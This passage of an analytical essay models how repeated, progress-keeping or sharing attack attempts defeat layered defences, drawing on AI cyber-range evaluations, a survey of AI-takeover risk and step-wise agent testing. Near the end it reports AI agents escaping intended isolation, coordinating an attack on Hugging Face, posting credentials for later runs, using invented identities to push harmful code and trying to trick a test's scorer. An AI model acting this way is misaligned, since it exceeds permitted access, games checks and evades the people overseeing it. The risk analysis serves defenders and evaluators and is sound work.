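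Other features of the experiment also affect the later stages. An agent can retry a machine many times without losing its earlier progress, so each rate is the chance of eventually passing a stage. All three stages share a limit of one hour and 300 turns, so a slow start leaves less time for the later stages. The researchers kept only networks where another agent, given instructions, had completed the whole chain. This removed 38% of the candidates, probably including many where a later stage was very hard or didn't work. The 1,148 networks contain only 287 different chains, each in four versions, so Jiang and colleagues put a cautious margin of eight percentage points on each model's overall success rate.

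A longer chain, AISI's 32-step network attack, gives a different picture. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the first version of that model finished 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. With equal, independent steps at the matching p of 0.963, the average before the first failure would be

0.963 + 0.963² + … + 0.963³² ≈ 18

The model got four steps further than the predicted average of 18. Differences between attempts can't explain this. If some attempts were much better than others, the weak ones would fail early, and the average would be below 18 for the same 30% finishing rate. The seven unfinished attempts alone averaged almost 18 steps, while the formula predicts about 12. Harder steps near the end would explain the result. Claude Opus 4.6's results also fit this explanation. It averaged 16 steps without ever finishing, but if all steps were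 equally hard, about a fifth of attempts with that average would finish.

Chance could also explain it. Even if the formula were exactly right, the average of only ten attempts would typically miss its expected value by about four steps, and Opus 4.6 would finish none of its ten attempts about 9% of the time.

The larger problem is that a failed step doesn't end an attempt in this test. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models could use up to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt, and an agent can return to a failed step within that budget. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still making progress when the budget ran out, and expects that it would have got further with a larger one. The 22 steps therefore measure how far the model gets on a fixed budget, while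 the formula's 18 is the number of steps it would complete before its first failure. These numbers could differ even if the steps were all equally difficult and independent.

A cleaner test would start some agents at the second stage, already in control of the first machine, and compare them with agents that had broken into it themselves. Jiang and colleagues mention runs from a standard starting point to isolate the difficulty of the later stages. If Kimi-K3 passed the second stage 87% of the time from a fresh start, the second stage would be easier than the first, and multiplying separately measured rates would be safe for these networks. If it passed only 74% of the time, the first stage's filtering of runs would explain the difference, and the product of the separate rates would underestimate q.

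## Attempts that share the same fate

Suppose a safe has a four-digit code, and 10,000 people can each enter one guess. Each guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. If everyone enters the same random number, the chance that the safe opens is also 1 in 10,000. If each person independently picks a number at random, the chance is 63%. If they divide up the numbers so that no two people enter the same one, the safe is certain to open.

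All three cases have the same number of attempts (N = 10,000), per-attempt probability (q = 1 in 10,000) and expected number of successes (Nq = 1). They differ only in how the attempts depend on one another. The formula P = 1 − (1 − q)^N is correct only for the second case, where the guesses are independent.

### Limits that hold under any dependence

However the attempts are linked, P is at least the largest single q and at most the sum of them all:

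max(q₁, q₂, …) ≤ P ≤ q₁ + q₂ + …

The lower limit holds because at least one attempt succeeds whenever the most promising one does. The upper limit holds because adding the q's counts an occasion with one success once and an occasion with three successes three times, so the total can't come out too low. (If the sum is above 100%, the limit is 100%.)

In the safe example, P is lowest when all the guesses are identical and highest when they are divided up. Independent attempts always give a P fairly close to the upper limit. Assuming independence can therefore underestimate P by a factor of at most 1.6 (100% divided by 63%), but it can overestimate P by a factor of about 6,300 if all the guesses at the safe are identical.

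The upper limit is most useful when the expected number of successes, Nq, is small. If a thousand attempts each have a one-in-a-million chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is at most 0.1%, however the attempts are linked. A defender who can show that Nq is tiny therefore doesn't need to investigate those links.

Linked attempts also tend to succeed together. If everyone at the safe enters the same number, they all get it right one time in 10,000. This matters for harms that need many successes, such as blacking out a country by disabling 100 substations at once. A hundred successes practically never happen when attempts are independent and only one is expected to succeed, but they are as likely as one success when the attempts are perfect copies.

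### Copies of one attack

Lohn notes that copies of a worm typically all succeed or all fail against a given target. Suppose attackers send a company a million worms in total, all copies of 20 designs, and each design independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working there. Extra copies of a design add nothing, so the probability of a break-in is 1 − 0.999^20, or about 2%. Treating the million copies as independent would make a break-in look almost certain.

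Copies are more useful against many targets than against one. A worm sent to 1,000 companies with different defences has up to 1,000 separate chances, but if all the companies run the same software, it has little more than one chance. Having many copies also helps an attacker who only wants to overwhelm a website with traffic, although Lohn points out that even these attacks face layers of filters.

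The AI agents in Lohn's calculations make every attempt different, but real agents' attempts may be much less varied. Two runs of one model rely on the same knowledge and have the same blind spots, even when they take different approaches. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, even 27 different students who had no contact with each other made the same programming mistakes.

Repeated runs of one model against one target can reasonably be treated as having the same q, with chance affecting each run separately. Their outcomes are then independent for anyone who knows q, but correlated for anyone who is uncertain about it.

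### When nobody knows q

Two dangers can both have an average q of 1 in 10,000. In the first, q is certain to be 1 in 10,000. In the second, there is a 10% chance that q is 1 in 1,000 and a 90% chance that it is zero, perhaps because q depends on whether the target has a particular flaw.

| Attempts (N) | P if q is known | P if q is uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.95% |
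| 1,000 | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 10.0% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 10.0% |

The two dangers are equally likely to cause a catastrophe with a single attempt, and nearly so with a hundred. But the probability of catastrophe from the second can never exceed 10%, because there is a 90% chance that the flaw is absent and every attempt will fail. Whether it involves 10,000 attempts or a million, the second danger is only about as likely to cause a catastrophe as 1,050 independent attempts that each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of success.

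The average is misleading because P is the probability of at least one success, and further successes don't raise it. If the flaw exists, 10,000 attempts produce ten successes on average, but one is enough for a catastrophe. So for a given average q and more than one attempt, uncertainty about q always lowers P.

It may seem odd that ignorance can link attempts that have no contact with one another. But here every failure is evidence that the flaw doesn't exist, which lowers the chance that the next attempt will succeed. After 5,000 failures, the probability that it exists has fallen from 10% to

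0.1 × 0.999^5000 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.999^5000) = 0.07%

and the next attempt has about a 1 in 1.3 million chance of success. If q were known to be 1 in 10,000, it would still be 1 in 10,000 after any number of failures.

The two dangers also need different defences. Halving the number of attempts from 10,000 to 5,000 lowers P from 63% to 39% in the first case, but only from 10.0% to 9.9% in the second, because 5,000 attempts are still plenty to exploit the flaw if it exists. Looking for the flaw and repairing it is a much better defence in the second case.

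### Two meanings of a one-in-a-thousand common cause

Suppose 1,000 attackers each face four barriers with p = 0.1, and an expert warns of a one-in-a-thousand chance that something will defeat all four barriers at once. The expert could mean that each attacker separately has this chance of finding a corrupt administrator who will switch the barriers off. Or the expert could mean a one-in-a-thousand chance that the software behind all four barriers has a flaw every attacker can use.

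With the administrator, P is 66.7%, as before. With the software flaw,

P = 0.001 + 0.999 × (1 − 0.9999^1000) = 9.6%

which is hardly more than the 9.5% without any common cause. The difference grows as the defender adds barriers:

| Barriers (k) | Separate chance for each attempt | One chance for all attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 66.7% | 9.6% |
| 6 | 63.3% | 0.2% |
| 8 | 63.2% | 0.1% |

Neither common cause goes away with more barriers, but the first keeps P above 63% and the second keeps it above only 0.1%.

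A common cause can also affect only some of the attempts. If the 1,000 attempts are spread evenly over ten companies, and each company has a one-in-a-thousand chance of employing an administrator who helps every attempt there, P is 1 − 0.999^10 × 0.9999^1000, or 10.4%. Anyone who estimates the chance of a common cause therefore has to say whether it applies to each attempt, each company or the whole world.

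Testing also works differently for the two kinds. Enough realistic tests of complete attempts will find a corrupt administrator. With the software flaw, either every test succeeds or almost none do. One test that exploits the flaw shows that the current software has it, but no amount of testing that software shows how likely the next version is to have a flaw.

Some of the conditions that Dung and Mai list as threats to alignment techniques are like the software flaw. If a model has generalised dangerously from its training, every copy of it has too.

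### Why repeated attempts can bring diminishing returns

On a single problem, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − q)^N, which shrinks quickly. If q is 0.1, it is 35% after ten attempts, 12% after twenty and 0.003% after a hundred. But when researchers gave language models many attempts at each of many problems, failures averaged across the problems declined far more slowly. They followed a power law, in which every tenfold increase in attempts cuts failures by the same factor.

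Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain the discrepancy. They examined data on Pythia, a family of language models, attempting 128 mathematics problems, and on efforts to get models such as Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini to comply with 159 harmful requests. On each individual problem or request, failure fell exponentially, as the formula predicts. The average fell slowly because the problems had very different q's, some of them tiny. A model soon solves the easy problems, and after thousands of attempts nearly all the remaining failures come from the hardest ones. (Strictly, the power law is for the negative logarithm of the average success rate, which is almost the same as the failure rate once failures are rare.)

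The explanation also accounts for one model, Llama 3 8B, that did not follow a power law. Every harmful request worked on it within the permitted number of attempts, so there were no nearly impossible requests to slow the decline in its average failure rate, which fell faster than any power law.

Schaeffer and colleagues also prove that the average failure rate falls in proportion to N^(−b) when the density of problems with success rate q is proportional to q^(b − 1) for small q. Under mild conditions, the converse holds as well. The Beta distribution, a standard way to describe a spread of probabilities, shows how this works. It has two parameters, α and β, and its density is proportional to

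q^(α − 1) × (1 − q)^(β − 1)

Its average is α/(α + β), and for a given average, a smaller α means more values close to zero. Write B(α, β) for the total area under this curve between q = 0 and q = 1. Averaging the chance of failure means multiplying the curve by (1 − q)^N, finding the new area and dividing by the old one. The multiplication only changes the second exponent from β − 1 to β + N − 1, so

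average failure = B(α, β + N) / B(α, β)

The area B(α, β) equals Γ(α)Γ(β)/Γ(α + β), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. Substituting this in and cancelling Γ(α) gives

average failure = [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + N) / Γ(α + β + N)]

The first bracket doesn't depend on N. When N is large, the second is close to N^(−α), so the average failure rate follows a power law with exponent α. If α is 1, the whole expression simplifies to β/(β + N).

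Schaeffer and colleagues average over many real problems. They don't apply the same algebra to one world with an unknown q, as we do here. The Beta distribution then describes uncertainty about q, and averaging the chance of failure over it gives the probability that all N attempts fail, or 1 − P. The table compares three states of knowledge, all with an average q of 1 in 10,000.

| Attempts (N) | P if q is known | P if α = 1, β = 9,999 | P if α = 0.1, β = 999.9 |
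| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 9.1% | 6.7% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 50.0% | 21.3% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 90.9% | 37.0% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 99.0% | 49.9% |

In the last column, q has a median of 1 in 1.7 million, but a small chance of much higher values raises its mean to 1 in 10,000. Increasing the number of attempts from 100,000 to a million then reduces the chance of no success by only about a fifth. P reaches 99% after about 46,000 attempts if q is known, 990,000 if α is 1, and 10^23 if α is 0.1.

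Researchers can estimate α from results on real problems, but nobody can estimate it for a single world in which no attempt has yet succeeded. An analyst who chooses an α of 0.1 instead of 1 lowers P for 100,000 attempts from 91% to 37% without learning anything new. The table therefore gives good reason to distrust calculations that treat q as known, but it doesn't provide a better value of P.

### From the Fermi paradox to AI risk

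The best-known argument of this kind is about aliens. The galaxy has so many stars that other civilisations can seem almost inevitable, yet nobody has seen any sign of them, a puzzle known as the Fermi paradox. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argue that the puzzle arises from treating very uncertain probabilities as if they were known.

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives the example of an imaginary galaxy of 100 billion stars, where each star is an attempt that must pass nine barriers to produce a civilisation. If the chance p of passing each barrier is 0.1, a star's chance q of producing a civilisation is one in a billion. The expected number of civilisations is then 100, and the chance of an empty galaxy is e^(−100), which is practically zero. If all stars instead share the same nine values of p, each drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 0.2,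 the average p is still 0.1 and the expected number of civilisations is still 100, but the chance of an empty galaxy is 21%.

This works because all the stars share the same nine unknown probabilities. If every star had its own nine, chosen separately from the same range, the galaxy would again almost never be empty, because high values for some stars would offset low values for others.

*'Dissolving' AI Risk* (Bates, 2022) applies the method to the danger that an AI system escapes human control and permanently disempowers humanity. Bates asked 42 people from online communities interested in the subject how likely each of six steps to this outcome was. The steps come from a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. The average answers ranged from 57%, for misbehaviour growing until it disempowers roughly everyone, to 97%, for strong incentives to build such systems. The product of the six averages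 is 18.7%. Bates then took one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this thousands of times. More than half of the resulting risks were below 3%, and Bates's headline estimate is 1.6%.

That estimate uses an unusual average, the geometric mean of the odds, which very low values pull down strongly. If there is a 90% chance that the risk is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 50%, the probability of catastrophe is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 5.1%, but the geometric mean of the odds gives 0.2%. The ordinary average of the simulated risks is about 9.6%, six times the headline figure.

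Drawing each step's answer from a different person also lowers the result. Suppose one expert gives 20% for each of six steps and another gives 90%. Multiplying each expert's answers gives 0.006% and 53%, which average 27%. Mixing their answers at random gives an average of 0.55^6, or 2.8%, because few mixtures contain only 90% answers. If the experts disagree because they have different views of the whole problem, the mixtures describe worlds that neither believes in. In the survey, multiplying each person's own answers and then averaging gives about 17%.

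A more basic difference from the Fermi paradox is that the galaxy has 100 billion stars, while the model of AI risk has a single AI system and therefore one attempt. For one attempt, P equals the average q, and uncertainty about q does not lower it. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord's effect would apply to AI if many systems could each cause the catastrophe and all shared the same unknown q.

The simulations show that the risk may be low in most possible worlds and very high in a few. Bates therefore concludes that funders should devote significantly more resources to finding out which kind of world we live in. This advice is sound whichever average one prefers, because a funder who learns that q is high can concentrate on lowering it, and one who learns that it is negligible can spend the money elsewhere.

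### When a new model changes q for every attempt

AI systems can go from a very low q to a very high one within a few releases. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger security than AISI's earlier 32-step network and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in, but two later OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, did so on every completed run.

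*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11. An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (EconoTimes, 2026).

The models started with a connection to the network but no account on it, and had to gain control of the research division's Windows systems. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) quotes AISI as saying that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools to do this. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run, and GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and $429.

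GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on this network, so its q there is above 78% at 95% confidence (0.78^12 is about 5%). Sol's q must have been far lower. Even if all three models had a 50% chance per run, the two newer ones would succeed in all 23 of their runs only one time in 8 million.

Further runs of Sol would have revealed very little about its successors. After watching Sol fail a thousand times, a defender could have correctly concluded that its q was below 0.3%, but would still have had no protection against GPT-6 Astra. Once a new model is out, everyone who attacks with it has the new q. Next year's attempts therefore all depend on how capable next year's models will be, which testing this year's models cannot settle.

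The 23 successes were also all against the same network, so any weakness in it was available every time. One weakness was accidental. Zorz reports that a misconfigured router let the model disguise its connections as internal ones and reach protected servers without first breaking into the outer machines. The results are strong evidence about this network but much weaker evidence about others.

Several other features made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, which hinder anyone using the public versions. The network's machines had automatic protection, but no people or AI systems responded to incidents. AISI had also turned off a Windows security feature that worked badly in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. But Zero Energy had none of the neglected old systems that probably make many real networks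 easier to enter. AISI also thinks larger budgets or human guidance could improve the models' results.

These caveats make it hard to say what q would be against a real company, but they don't explain the gap between the models, since Sol failed on the same network. Constantin reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy. After the tests, AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

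## Attempts that keep their progress

Most of the calculations so far used *full reset*, where one failed try ends the attempt and the next attempt starts again at the first barrier. This rule fits a smuggler who loses the cargo at the second border and has to find another. But a burglar who copies the key to the front gate and then fails to open the safe still has the key the next night. That case calls for *retained progress*, where a barrier once passed stays passed and a failure uses up only that try.

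With four barriers and a one-in-ten chance of passing each (p = 0.1), an attacker needs an average of 11,110 tries if each failure sends them back to the first barrier, but only 40 if they keep their progress.

### The two watchmakers

Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, imagines two watchmakers, Hora, who prospers, and Tempus, who loses his shop. Their watches have about 1,000 parts each, and customers keep phoning them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch, so when he answers the phone he loses only the unit he is working on.

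Simon supposed a 1% chance of a call while a watchmaker added any one part, and estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long per watch as Hora. Saltzer (1996) corrects the figure to 1,973 in *Suggestions for classroom discussion of* Simon's paper. Tempus needs about 2.3 million steps per watch and Hora needs 1,174.

Saltzer's method also gives the 11,110. Passing one barrier takes T = 1/p tries on average. Let Sₖ be the average number of tries needed to get past k barriers under full reset. Before each try at the last barrier, the attacker has to pass the other k − 1, which takes Sₖ₋₁ tries on average, and the last barrier needs T tries. So

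Sₖ = T × (Sₖ₋₁ + 1) = T + T² + … + T^k

With T = 10 and k = 4, this is 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,110. An attacker who keeps their progress needs ten tries on average at each barrier and never has to pass one twice, so the average total is k × T = 40.

Hora's method lies between the two rules, because a call still destroys an unfinished unit. Each finished unit is a *checkpoint*, a point behind which later failures can't push the work back. An attacker who has only one checkpoint gains a lot from it if it comes in the right place:

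| Checkpoints | Average number of tries |
| --- | --- |
| None | 11,110 |
| After the third barrier | 1,110 + 10 = 1,120 |
| After the second barrier | 110 + 110 = 220 |
| After every barrier | 40 |

A checkpoint halfway saves 98% of the tries, because the attacker then never needs more than two passes in a row.

An attacker limited to 40 tries has about a 0.3% chance of finishing under full reset, because they need four passes in a row. Such a run can start at the first try or right after a failure at any of 36 later points, which gives 0.0001 + 36 × 0.9 × 0.0001 = 0.0033. Under retained progress, the four passes don't have to be consecutive. The chances of getting zero, one, two or three passes in 40 tries are 1.5%, 6.6%, 14.2% and 20.0%, so the chance of getting at least four is 58%.

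In most real dangers, a failure erases some progress and leaves the rest. Passing Mueller's twenty barriers to nuclear terrorism, at 50% each, would take an average of about 2.1 million tries at individual barriers if every failure sent the group back to the start, and 40 if the group never had to repeat a barrier it had passed. A group that has trained a metalworker keeps the skill after a failed theft, but a group whose uranium the police have seized is nearly back at the beginning, and its members may be in prison. Mueller's figure of one in a million therefore applies to a group that gets only one try at each barrier. A group that can fail at some barriers and try again has a better chance.

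An attacker also has to recognize progress in order to keep it. Simon illustrates this with a safe that has ten dials of 100 settings each. A thief turning the dials blindly would have to test fifty billion billion combinations on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the thief can solve the dials one at a time and needs to try only 500 settings on average. The faulty safe has as many possible combinations as a working one, but the thief can learn which parts of a wrong guess were right. A login page can withhold this kind of feedback by showing the same error message for a wrong username as for a wrong password.

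### The hardest barrier sets the time

Under retained progress, the average number of tries is a sum:

1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + … + 1/pₖ

The hardest barrier usually accounts for most of the expected tries. Suppose three barriers each have a pass probability of 0.5 and a fourth has 0.01. The attacker needs 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106 tries on average, 94% of them at the fourth barrier. Halving p at one of the easy barriers adds two tries to the average, while halving it at the hard one adds 100. Under full reset, the choice of barrier would matter much less, because halving any one p halves q.

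Lohn uses this sum to model attackers who learn, counting only the failures. Such an attacker fails 98 times on average against two defences that each let through 2% of tries. If one lets through 1% and the other 3%, the average rises to 131, so assuming that every defence has the average p is again the cautious choice for a defender. In Lohn's extreme case, each defence stops the first try and the attacker then knows exactly how to beat it, so ten defences would last only twenty tries.

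Retained progress also undermines the most encouraging result for defenders, that a few more barriers can offset a huge increase in attempts. Adding a fifth barrier with p = 0.1 raises the average number of tries from 11,110 to 111,110 under full reset, but only from 40 to 50 under retained progress. If barriers stay broken, a defender who wants to hold out ten times as long needs ten times as many barriers, or one that is much harder than the rest.

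It may be cheaper to take the progress away. A company that changes its passwords and rebuilds its machines on a fixed schedule sends an intruder back to the start even if nobody has noticed the intrusion. Suppose it does this after every ten tries. The intruder then has to get all four passes within one set of ten, which has a probability of 1.3%. Over 40 tries, or four sets, the chance of success is 1 − 0.987^4, or 5%, compared with 58% if the company repairs nothing. (Repairs that follow a detection can do more.)

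### How risk grows with the number of tries

Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, study an AI agent that has a budget of B tries at a task with k steps. When p is small, the chance that it completes the task within the budget is about

B × p^k under full reset

(Bp)^k / k! under retained progress

where k! is k × (k − 1) × … × 1, so 4! is 24. Both formulas come from counting. Any particular set of k tries has a probability of p^k of all being passes. Under full reset the k passes must follow one another directly, and there are about B places for such a run to start. Under retained progress they can fall anywhere, and there are about B^k/k! ways to choose k tries out of B.

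The second formula works only when Bp is well below one. For 40 tries at p = 0.1, it gives a probability of over 1,000%.

An agent with B = 100 tries at four steps, each with p = 0.001, has about a 1 in 10 billion chance of finishing under full reset and a 4 in a million chance if it keeps its progress. With one checkpoint halfway, the chance is about B²p⁴/2, or 5 in a billion. Doubling the number of tries doubles the chance under full reset, quadruples it with the checkpoint and multiplies it by sixteen if the agent keeps its progress. Doubling the tries therefore helps an agent that keeps its progress as much as doubling p at every step, whereas for separate attempts doubling N did far less than doubling p at every barrier.

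If there are only a few steps between two checkpoints, an agent with many tries is almost certain to get through them, so they add little to the defence. With p = 0.1, a single step between checkpoints takes an average of ten tries, while three steps in a row with no checkpoint between them take an average of 1,110. If an agent with 200 tries faces both, it will nearly always pass the single step, so its chance of finishing depends on the three-step run.

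All this affects how much developers can infer from a clean test record. Agents so rarely complete dangerous tasks that developers sometimes test them one step at a time. They start the agent at a point where the earlier steps are already done and see whether it can complete the next one. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reanalyse a published test of this kind, in which two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models attempted a four-step task. Each model had ten unaided runs at every step and failed all forty.

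Suppose a developer wants to claim, at 97.5% confidence, that a model has at most a 1% chance of completing the task. Forty failures support this claim for up to 185 tries if each failure resets all progress, but for only 10 tries if progress is retained.

These limits come from asking how high p could be without making the record too surprising. If p were 8.8% at every step, forty failures in a row would have a probability of 0.912^40, or 2.5%. A single complete attempt would then succeed one time in 16,600, so 166 attempts would carry a risk of 1%. That is roughly 185 tries, since most attempts end at the first step. If the model kept its progress, however, it would need only four passes in any positions, and the chance of that is already 0.8% for ten tries and 1.2% for eleven. (The pass probabilities could also be unequal. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues used a computer search to check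 that no combination consistent with the record breaks the limit at 185 tries.)

The gap in required tests widens as the number of tries grows. For a million tries and a risk limit of 1 in 10,000, the four steps together need about 1,200 clean tests under full reset and 16 million under retained progress.

Testing by steps still takes far fewer tests under full reset. A developer who tested only complete attempts would need about 61,000 failures, rather than forty step tests, to support the same 1% limit for 166 attempts. But the forty tests are enough only if the agent's chance of passing each step in deployment is never higher than its chance from the prepared state, whatever has happened before. The tests can't verify this assumption.

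This can go wrong in several ways. An agent that reaches the third step on its own may have tools and information that the testers' prepared state lacks. It may learn from its failures. Or a hidden flaw in the target may help at every step, so that agents that pass one step will also pass the rest. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite 2024 research by Højmark and others that found that estimates built up from steps can be lower than agents' success rates on whole tasks. They also assume that the agent can't skip a step or find another route. The 185 and the 10 are therefore useful mainly for comparing the two rules, and neither would be a safe limit on what a real model should be allowed to do.

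### When attackers share what they gain

One attacker's progress can also help others. With 40 attackers and four barriers, a grid with a row for each attacker and a column for each barrier has 160 squares. A marked square means that the attacker would pass that barrier in a single try. With p = 0.1, the grid has 16 marked squares on average.

If the attackers work separately, one of them has to pass all four barriers, so some row must have four marks. If a pass by anyone opens the barrier for everyone, each column needs only one mark. The two probabilities are

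P = 1 − (1 − p^k)^N for separate attempts

P = (1 − (1 − p)^N)^k for shared progress

Suppose 40 attackers face four barriers, and each attacker has a 10% chance of breaking any given barrier. If each attacker must break all four alone, the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.4%. If a barrier broken by one attacker stays open for the rest, it holds only when all 40 fail, which has probability 0.9^40, or 1.5%. Each barrier is therefore broken 98.5% of the time, and all four are broken with probability 0.985^4, or 94%.

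| Attackers (N) | P if separate | P if they share progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 18% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 60% |
| 40 | 0.4% | 94% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 99.99% |

It takes about 6,900 separate attempts to make a success as likely as not, but only 18 attackers who share.

Engineers know this result as a rule about spare parts. Suppose a torch needs a battery and a bulb, and each works 90% of the time. Someone who carries a second complete torch has light with probability 1 − (1 − 0.81)², or 96.4%. Someone who carries a spare battery and a spare bulb instead has light with probability (1 − 0.1²)², or 98.0%, because a good battery from one pair can power a good bulb from the other. Barlow and Proschan proved that spares for each component are at least as good as spares for the whole system. Griffith (1997) explains in *Some Redundancy Results for Continuum Structure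 Functions* that the two are equally good only if the system works whenever any one component works. In an attack, getting past each barrier is a component, and the attack works only if it gets past all of them.

The theorem is true because a row with four marks puts a mark in every column of the grid. Attackers who share progress therefore succeed whenever separate attackers would. This holds for any pattern of marks, so neither the barriers nor the attackers need to be independent.

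The size of the advantage depends on how independent the attempts are. The 94% figure assumes that each try at a barrier has an independent chance of success. If all 40 attackers were perfect copies, every row of the grid would be the same, and sharing would leave P at 0.01%. If they differ but one barrier is beyond all of them, progress on the other barriers doesn't help.

The comparison is also slightly unfair to the separate attackers. Most of them fail at the first barrier and stop, so together they make only about 44 tries, while the 40 who share make 160. With 160 tries, the separate attackers would make about 144 attempts and their P would rise to 1.4%, still far below 94%.

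A group that shares all its progress needs no fewer tries on average than one attacker who keeps all progress, but it can finish sooner. A lone attacker needs an average of 40 tries, one after another. Forty attackers who all try the current barrier at the same time need an average of 4.06 rounds, and ten attackers need 6.1. No group, however large, can finish in fewer than four rounds, because nobody can try a barrier until someone has passed the one before it.

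The hardest barrier matters most for groups as well. Suppose 40 sharing attackers have one round at each of four barriers, three with p = 0.5 and one with p = 0.01. They are practically certain to open the easy ones, so P is 33%, the chance that at least one of the 40 passes the hard one. Halving p at the hard barrier lowers P to 18%, while halving it at an easy one changes almost nothing. Adding ordinary barriers is impractical, because holding 40 sharing attackers to a P of 1% would take 310 barriers with p = 0.1. Four such barriers would keep P below 1% against 40 separate attempts.

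Lohn's model of attackers who learn leaves out sharing between them, on the grounds that attackers would hesitate to share widely in case defenders listened in and repaired the broken defences. This assumption is reasonable for rival criminals but poor for many copies of an AI system working on the same problem for the same operator. In July 2026, two groups of AI agents shared their progress although nobody had intended them to.

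### Two cases of sharing between AI agents

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge that the institute gave to seven models. The agents had access to the open internet, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 runs, agents took unsanctioned actions online that affected real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

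One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for using the accounts and material it had created. Later agents found and used these. AISI had set up the runs as separate attempts, each starting from nothing, but online accounts remain after a run ends, so the later agents started with one barrier already cleared.

The most serious attempts failed. In one, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used invented identities to press for its approval, but a human reviewer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being watchful. In the terms used here, the easy barriers stayed open for later agents, but a hard one stopped them.

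The incident shows that sharing between supposedly separate runs can happen without anyone arranging it, but it doesn't measure how much the sharing raised the chance of success. Nor is 10 runs in 122 an estimate of how often agents would behave like this elsewhere. Most of the 19 actions belonged to a single line of activity by one agent, so they can't be counted as 19 independent events. Faulty instructions led some agents to believe that they couldn't solve the challenge by the intended route, although others misbehaved with correct instructions. AISI can't yet say when the agents understood that they were acting on the real world.

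A larger case occurred earlier that month at OpenAI, which was running tens of thousands of agents on a different cybersecurity test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

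The attack advanced much as the formula for shared progress assumes. One agent found a working login credential and posted it for the others. The next day the same agent found a weakness, a second agent reproduced it and posted the method, and hundreds of others abandoned their other work to use it. By the afternoon one of them had got much deeper into the company's systems. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes how the agent that had set up the message board passed its accumulated work to a successor with more computing resources as its budget ran down.

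Sharing also let agents learn from experiments that ruined another agent's run. Such an experiment is useless to an agent working alone. On the message board, agents that were nearly out of budget, or thought they had already spoiled their own chances, volunteered to run these experiments or gave in to pressure to do so. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached some milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone.

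Wijk and colleagues are less sure how much the cooperation helped overall. The agents duplicated one another's work, got into conflicts over shared tools and, in the period the investigators examined, never achieved their main aim, a general way to trick the test's automatic scorer. The investigators found it difficult to tell how much of the coordination advanced that aim and how much was a distraction. Forty agents that share their progress are therefore likely to do worse than the formula's 94%, which assumes that when one agent passes a hurdle, all the others benefit at once, and that sharing takes no effort.

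## Attempts that are detected and stopped

An attacker who keeps all progress will eventually get past any barrier that can be passed. The barrier can still protect its owner, because each failed try gives someone a chance to notice the attacker. For example, a burglar could open most locks given all night, but few burglars can work that long without being noticed.

Lohn's 2019 paper calls this a delay strategy. The barriers only have to delay the attacker, not stop them, so that the defender has time to find and expel them.

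### The race at each barrier

Let d be the chance that a failed try leads the defender to notice and stop the attacker. Each try can then end in three ways. The attacker passes the barrier with probability p, is caught with probability (1 − p)d, or fails unnoticed with probability (1 − p)(1 − d) and is back where they were. If a is the chance of passing the barrier before being caught, then

a = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)a

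because an attacker who fails unnoticed has the same chance as before. Solving for a gives

a = p / (p + d − pd)

When p and d are both small, pd is negligible and a is about p/(p + d).

Suppose a lock opens on one try in a hundred, and each failed try has a 9% chance of alerting guards. Burglars with unlimited time would all get in, after an average of 100 tries, but the guards stop about nine in ten of them. This is the same protection as a lock that opens on one try in ten but allows each burglar only one try.

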